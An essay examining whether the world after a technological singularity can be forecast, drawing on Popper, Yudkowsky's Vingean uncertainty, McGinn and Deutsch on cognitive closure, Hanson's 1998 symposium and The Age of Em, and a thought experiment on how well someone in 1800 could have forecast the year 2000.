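People today can predict some things about the world after a singularity, but not what they would most like to know. Physics rules out some outcomes, economics makes others more likely, and a very capable mind will probably get what it wants even if nobody can foresee how. But nobody can describe a discovery before someone has made it. A person in 1800 who wondered about the year 2000 was in much the same position, except that humans ran the world at both dates. That difference may matter a great deal, because nobody knows whether superhuman minds would have ideas that no human could understand.

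The claim that a singularity is a horizon people today can't see beyond combines four obstacles to forecasting. People can't yet know what will be discovered later, a more intelligent agent's actions are hard to predict, the concepts needed to describe the future may not exist yet, and human minds may be unable to form them.

### Knowledge that nobody has yet

The philosopher of science Karl Popper argued in 1957 that nobody can predict the course of history. His target was "historicism", his name for theories such as Marx's that claim to have found laws of historical development and use them to predict what comes next. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, goes through the five steps of the argument:

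1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Nobody can therefore predict the course of history.
4. A theory of history comparable to theoretical physics is therefore impossible.
5. Historicism therefore fails.

The argument depends on step 2. Popper found this step convincing on its own, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". A physicist who could write out next year's theory would already have the theory. Popper also claimed to have a formal proof, which he published in 1982. *Can we predict the future course of history?* reports that he meant it to show that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results. Roughly, a machine can find out what it will calculate tomorrow only by doing the calculation today, in which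 case it already has the result.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that step 2 is true only by definition. A professor who tells a class that they can't know the answers to exam questions whose answers they don't know is right, but he hasn't shown that the exam contains any such questions. Likewise, Popper's reasoning doesn't show how much of tomorrow's knowledge is out of reach today. The article accepts that a great deal of it probably is, but notes that people at the beginning of the twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to build it.

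Predicting the singularity is like predicting television before its invention, since nobody who predicts superhuman machines can say exactly how to build them. Using Popper to argue that the future beyond a singularity is unknowable therefore also undermines the prediction that one will arrive, because its arrival depends on knowledge that nobody has yet. According to *Making AI Inevitable*, the systems theorist Graeme Snooks has accused Kurzweil of unscientific historicism.

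McDonough adds that a published forecast is itself new knowledge, and people who act on it can make it false. Capitalists could read Marx and change their practices to prevent a revolution. Governments and AI companies can likewise read Vinge and change theirs.

Popper's argument applied as well in 1800 as it does now, so it gives no reason to expect a special barrier at a singularity. He also accepted that economists could predict what would happen under stated conditions. His argument does give good reason to expect surprises wherever people still have a lot to learn.

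### Predicting a smarter player

Yudkowsky had used the chess computer Deep Blue to explain why people can't predict what a smarter mind will do. In *Belief in Intelligence*, he argued that they can sometimes still predict the outcome. If he had to guess the next move of Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, he would make the same guess as for a weaker grandmaster in the same position. Yet he would confidently expect Kasparov to beat the grandmaster. Similarly, when a friend drives you to the airport through a strange city, you can predict that you will arrive without knowing which turns your friend will take.

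*Vingean uncertainty*, named after Vinge, makes the point more precisely. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you give each a 5 per cent chance, while a second player picks its moves at random using the same odds. Your predictions of the next move are identical for both players, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat the random player. A move you thought unlikely probably has a merit you missed if Deep Blue makes it, but is probably a blunder if the random player does.

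You can therefore predict what a smarter agent will achieve without predicting how it will do it. But you need to know what it wants, that it is capable enough to get it, and that no equally capable agent wants the opposite. If a singularity produced many rival minds, the outcome would be harder to predict, as in a match between two champions.

Writers also disagree, without a superhuman mind to study, about whether such a mind would keep its original aims. The physicist Deutsch (2019) wrote in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that a chess program can only try to win, but a machine with general intelligence could decide in the middle of a game to play for the most interesting position, or invent a new game. Bostrom argued in 1998 that a superintelligence would not change its most basic values, and that the idea of a clever machine revolting in favour of some worthier goal comes from human psychology.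 If Bostrom is right, a forecaster mainly has to find out what values the builders will give the machine and whether they will make a mistake, but knowing those values might not help for long if Deutsch is right.

Even a correct prediction of this sort leaves out most of what people would want to know. For example, the prediction that Kasparov will win fits an enormous number of final positions. *Vingean uncertainty* also describes a case in which observers don't know the aim at all. If they found an alien machine full of metal pipes and superconducting cables, they could infer that it moved energy efficiently for some purpose. Since most aims require energy, people can reasonably expect powerful minds to collect it, but they can infer little from that about how anybody would live.

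### Concepts that do not exist yet

A person in the tenth century could have thought of some clever ways for people in the twentieth to cool their houses. *Strong uncontainability* gives the examples of moving somewhere cooler and diverting a stream through the living room. But nobody would have suggested air conditioning, because it depends on physical laws that nobody knew then. Even someone who had a complete blueprint, but didn't know how pressure affects temperature or that electricity can drive a compressor, would have had no reason to expect the device to cool anything.

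The example involves no difference in intelligence, since people were biologically the same in both centuries. That makes it a strong argument against assuming we already have all the concepts we need. The same page gives arguments on the other side. Some subjects are well enough understood that surprises are unlikely, and even a very clever agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemicals. The lack of any sign of aliens is also weak evidence against undiscovered physics that allows travel faster than light, because such physics would make their absence even harder to explain.

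A closer comparison is with Fowler Wright and Campbell, who wrote about machines that design better machines without having the concept of a program. Nothing in their stories suggests that they knew something was missing. People today may likewise have described much of what follows a singularity correctly and still lack the idea that would explain it. But Wright and Campbell were imagining how superior machines might arise, whereas forecasters now want to know what happens after the machines have taken over invention, which is further off and probably harder to predict.

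### Ideas that people could never grasp

An engineer could have taught someone from the tenth century how an air conditioner works. In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn described a kind of ignorance that teaching can't fix, which he called cognitive closure. A mind is closed to a property of the world if it can never form the concepts needed to grasp that property. The property may still be real, as electrons are real although monkeys can't conceive of them.

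McGinn thought that people could not understand whatever links the brain with consciousness. We observe experiences only by looking inward and brain cells only by examining brains, and he argued that no concept we could form in either way would connect the two. A differently built mind might find the connection obvious. But people's failure to explain consciousness so far does not show whether the problem is impossible for them or merely very hard.

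Deutsch thinks that nothing is closed to us in this way. His reasoning runs as follows:

1. All thinking is a form of computation.
2. A universal computer can carry out any computation that another computer can, given enough time and memory.
3. The human brain is universal in this sense.
4. "Hence human brains can think anything that AGIs can", where an AGI is a machine with general intelligence, and technology can make up any difference in speed or memory.

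*David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes a longer version from his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). The astrophysicist Martin Rees had suggested that some aspects of reality might be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replied that people already use computers to extend their speed and memory, as they once used pencil and paper. He wrote that if Rees meant a barrier other than speed or memory, the claim was as arbitrary as a belief in the supernatural.

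Readers discussing the passage objected that carrying out a computation is not the same as understanding it. One said that with a big enough notebook and unlimited time, they could work through a huge calculation and have no idea what the answer meant. Another wrote that in kindergarten he could have performed every step of a piece of logic without knowing why.

The difference in speed is also larger than Deutsch's wording suggests. On Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's speed, a person working by hand at one calculation per second would need about 317 million years to follow one second of human thought. A computer could do the work, but then the person would have to trust the result. One reader accepted that he might come to understand anything if engineers slowly extended his brain until the additions were part of his own mind. But he pointed out that this future self could not come back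 and explain it to his present self. So even if Deutsch is right about what people could become, people today may still be unable to understand some of what lies ahead.

Closure therefore remains possible, but nobody has produced a clear example, and we might not recognise one if it existed. Deutsch's view also helps forecasters less than it seems to, because he thinks people could understand the ideas of later minds once somebody explained them, but could not predict them. Deutsch, who follows Popper, holds that nobody can prove what a thinking machine will never think except by running it.

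### The symposium of 1998

Most of these arguments had already appeared in a debate that Hanson organised about Vinge's idea. Hanson invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did so, counting himself. Vinge then answered them, and anyone could join a discussion on the Extropians mailing list from 6 to 20 September 1998.

The commentators included the novelists Gregory Benford, David Brin and Damien Broderick, the philosophers Bostrom and Max More, and the physicist Michael Nielsen. Sandberg, Yudkowsky, Alexander Chislenko, Peter McCluskey, Mitchell Porter and Damien Sullivan also commented. Minsky, Moravec and Freeman Dyson were invited but did not comment.

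Most people who discussed the horizon denied that it was absolute. Bostrom pointed out that it is a strong claim that nobody can know much about the world after a singularity, however hard they try. If that were true, nobody would have reason to try to make a singularity go well, because nobody could tell which actions would help. He thought some predictions were fairly safe, such as that a superintelligence would spread into space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also distinguished predicting a future from imagining what it would be like to live in it. If you knew that future minds wanted as much pleasure as possible, you might predict how they would arrange matter and still have no idea what they felt.

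Nielsen argued that an event is unpredictable only if you have to give every outcome the same probability. Before the 1996 American election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but it was likely. Nielsen also thought physics and computer science could reveal much more than they had. In 1982 physicists used only facts available since the 1920s to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Present theories may well imply other limits on future machines that nobody has worked out yet. He was much less confident about forecasting social and political institutions, which people find hard enough to predict in their own society.

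Max More doubted that the change would be abrupt, because a superintelligence would still have to wait for the results of experiments, raise money and work with slower people and companies. "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity", he wrote. Benford similarly thought that anyone who disappeared beyond our view would still have physical needs to protect from the people left behind.

Yudkowsky, still a teenager, most strongly defended the view that people cannot know what lies beyond a singularity. Asked what life would be like afterward, he answered "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question. He argued that our expectations all depend on evolution, everyday physics or the rivalries of mortal creatures, and that none of these would survive. Yet in the same essay he made a fairly specific forecast, imagining the Earth and Sun being turned into computing elements. His later argument about Kasparov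 is closer to what his critics had said.

Hanson criticized Vinge's comparison of people with goldfish, which assumes that minds can be ranked and that lower ones can't understand those far above them. He thought the important difference was whether a mind could think abstractly. Since people can and goldfish can't, he expected people to understand the general nature of minds much more capable than their own. He also pointed out that groups already understand and manage systems too complex for any one member. He saw the future fading into "a fog of possibilities", as it always has, and complained that talk of a wall had stopped many clever people from thinking about what lay beyond it.

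This is a good answer to the absolute version of the horizon. It works less well against the milder version Vinge adopted in his reply, that later advances would be harder to understand than past ones. Someone who understands the general nature of a mind may still have very little idea what it will do next.

### What economics and physics still say

Hanson later tried to show how much a forecaster could say. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) assumes that people learn to copy human brains into computers, then applies ordinary economics to the result. If running a copy of a skilled lawyer costs one dollar an hour and anyone can make more copies, competition will push a lawyer's hourly wage towards one dollar, because at any higher wage making another copy would be profitable. The argument doesn't require knowing what the copies think about or what the laws will be.

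Hanson's forecasts assume separate workers who compete and owners whose property is secure. Vinge had imagined minds that merge, divide and share parts of themselves. In such a world, it would be hard to say what a wage was or who received it. The forecasts are therefore much better suited to large numbers of fast, human-like minds than to strange ones. They also would not apply to a single mind that controlled everything, since it would have nobody to trade with.

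Physical limits depend less on what the minds are like. Bostrom had pointed out that the speed of light restricts how fast a civilization can spread. Energy sets another limit. People now use about 20 trillion watts. If that doubled every year, it would equal the Sun's entire output in about 44 years. Growth would then have to slow unless the minds could draw on other stars, and they could not reach many of those in time.

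Limits like these rule out some outcomes but leave a vast range of possibilities open. They also assume that present physics is right about the speed of light and the conservation of energy. *Strong uncontainability* raises the question of how far anyone can trust that assumption about machines a million years from now. It is still much better than any guess about what the machines will want.

### Has a singularity already happened?

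The statistician Cosma Shalizi did not take up Hanson's invitation. Twelve years later, in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), he wrote that the singularity had already happened, as the industrial revolution, and was over by the end of 1918. In his account, technology had grown exponentially and unpredictably, human life had changed beyond recognition, and railways and telegraphs (examples he does not give) had overcome old limits of distance and time. The period had also produced markets and bureaucracies, which are vast, inhuman systems for processing information.

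Shalizi introduced this as a "semi-crank pet notion", but it is a good argument about the horizon. People did pass through a change that earlier generations could not have foreseen, and their descendants find the result ordinary. The argument applies less well to the claim of an intelligence explosion, since no nineteenth-century machine designed its successor. Shalizi himself says that markets and bureaucracies are not intelligent in the way we experience intelligence. His argument supports the view that people can adapt to a great change they did not foresee, but it doesn't show that they would remain in charge afterwards.

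Bill Benzon, who writes about culture and cognition, similarly describes several such breaks, each a change in how people think. With the linguist David Hays, he traced these changes to speech, writing, calculation and computing. On his account, the Romans could not conceive of the universe as clockwork, and cheaper books alone would not have changed that. This is the air-conditioning problem applied to a whole civilization. Benzon's claim is hard to test, because the absence of an idea from surviving texts doesn't show that nobody could have had it.

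In *Vico's Singularity*, written shortly after Vinge's death in 2024, the political scientist Henry Farrell was more interested in whether people understand the world they already have. He began with Giambattista Vico, an eighteenth-century Italian philosopher who held that people can understand history because they made it. He contrasted this view with Franz Kafka's novels, whose characters struggle with human institutions too complicated to understand. Farrell thinks the industrial revolution created this dilemma and that arguments about the singularity are footnotes to it.

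Farrell expects AI to resemble markets, bureaucracies and democracies, which nobody fully understands but which people live with, restrain and play off against one another. He thinks both sides of the argument about AI are probably wrong. One side assumes that superhuman machines will be reasoning beings whose goals we can work out, which is the assumption behind Yudkowsky's chess example. The other welcomes technology as an inhuman force that will sweep human understanding away.

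If Farrell is right, the horizon matters less than Vinge thought, because people can govern things they can't predict in detail. But markets and bureaucracies consist largely of human beings, who slow them down and can refuse to cooperate. Farrell's comparison also depends on AI having no will of its own, at least for some time. If that changed, his reassurance would no longer apply.

### What someone in 1800 could have said about 2000

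Imagining how a well-read European in 1800 might have described the year 2000 can show what kinds of forecast remain accurate after a great change.

In 1800, Malthus had just published figures that could be used to forecast population. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that the world had a thousand million people and that every 25 years farmers could add as much food as the whole world then produced. At that rate, there would be food for nine billion people by 2000. Extending the eighteenth century's growth rate of roughly half a per cent a year would have given only 2.7 billion. The actual population in 2000 was 6.1 billion, so the two methods together would have given a reasonable range.

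McDonough treats Malthus as an example of a failed forecast, because mass starvation did not follow and Malthus couldn't have known about later farming methods or birth control. But population did stay below the limit Malthus set. He was wrong about the reason, since he expected mainly hunger and vice to keep it there.

Forecasts of other quantities would have been much worse. A mail coach averaged about 12 kilometres an hour, and nobody had ever travelled far on land much faster than a horse could. Extending that trend would not have predicted airliners, which flew at about 900 kilometres an hour.

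| Kind of forecast | What a person in 1800 could have got right | What that person would probably have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities | A population of several billion; the solar eclipse of August 1999 | The speed of travel; the fall in births |
| Constraints | No machine would run for ever without fuel; chemistry would not turn lead into gold | Physicists would make a little gold from bismuth by other means |
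| Institutions | Banks, universities and an American presidential election | The end of most monarchies; computer companies |
| Concepts | More powerful engines; new uses for electricity | Genes, radio and software |

Predictions based on physical constraints have held up best. The French Academy of Sciences stopped examining designs for perpetual motion machines in 1775, and nobody had built a working one by 2000. But even a sound constraint can apply more narrowly than people think. The belief that nobody could change one element into another was right about chemical reactions but not nuclear ones.

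Some institutions were also easy to predict. The American constitution already required a presidential election every four years, so 2000 would be an election year. Condorcet had gone further, predicting equal rights for women and funds to support people in old age. He reasoned from the principle that people would gradually remove inequalities they could not justify, and this worked better than extrapolating a trend would have.

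Concepts were the worst category. A reader in 1800 would have known every word in the sentence "The server crashed because it ran out of memory," but might have pictured a forgetful waiter dropping a tray. The reader lacked the concept but could have learned it in an afternoon, starting with a clerk who follows written instructions and runs out of paper.

This test can easily look too encouraging, because we know which forecasts came true and a reader in 1800 did not. That reader could find Condorcet's forecasts about pensions alongside Godwin's about giving up sleep. Galluzzo adds Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), which he calls arguably the first work of science fiction. It imagined an artificial person, but one made by reanimating the dead. A reader could have chosen sensibly among the constraints, which had evidence behind them, but had much less evidence for judging the rest.

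The test may also understate the problem. Many of the institutions lasted because people in 2000 still wanted money, learning and a say in government. A forecaster who expects institutions to survive a singularity too has to assume that humans will still make the important decisions, or that whatever replaces them will care about similar things.

### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

Recent forecasts of a world after superintelligence follow much the same pattern. In their 2025 paper on preparing for an intelligence explosion, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse listed problems that institutions would face, such as new weapons, the legal status of digital minds and claims to resources in space. They also included a category for problems nobody has thought of, a sensible way to allow for missing concepts.

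The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, also from 2025, continues past the arrival of superintelligence. It warns that the part up to the end of 2026 is much better grounded than the rest, because after that AI would start to affect its own development. Altman relied on human nature when he wrote that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes.

Others avoid forecasting that far ahead. *Making AI Inevitable* reports that the economist Daron Acemoglu deliberately limited his estimate of AI's effects to ten years. The same article cites a remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that optimists and pessimists about AI differ mainly in temperament. Hinton attributed his own worry to being "mildly depressed". If he is right that temperament also explains other people's views, their disagreements are weak evidence about what lies beyond a singularity.

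### Does the horizon recede?

Chislenko preferred the term "Concept Horizon" because a horizon depends on where the observer stands. He thought most people in 1998 had already lost sight of where technology was going, while those who worked on it could see further. Sullivan similarly thought rapid progress might bewilder a bystander, but he saw no reason why the people causing it should be unable to follow it.

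Part of what lay beyond Vinge's horizon has become easier to predict since 1993, when he had to allow for four routes to superhuman minds. Researchers can now study how the leading neural networks behave and where they fail, so anyone describing the first superhuman machines can start from existing systems.

Faster progress has the opposite effect. Suppose forecasts about technology are useful for about twenty years at the pace of the late twentieth century. If progress became ten times as fast, they would be useful for two years, and at a hundred times the pace, for about ten weeks. People might understand each step as well as before but still be unable to plan careers or laws around what came next. This version of the horizon is easier to defend than Vinge's wall because it requires only fast progress, not minds that people can't comprehend.

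Later minds would also be unable to predict past a certain point. Popper's claim about prediction covered calculating machines as well as people, so a superintelligence could not know its future discoveries in advance either. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* treats uncertainty as a limit on how far ahead any intelligence can predict. In weather forecasting, for example, small errors double roughly every two days, so measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by only about twenty days.

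A machine that designed a cleverer successor would also be in the position of Deep Blue's programmers, who could not predict its moves but could trust it to try to win because they understood how it chose them. *Vingean uncertainty* calls this kind of reasoning "Vingean reflection" and notes that researchers have only slowly begun to formalise it. Without a similar understanding of its successor, each generation of machines would know no more than we do about what it was about to create.
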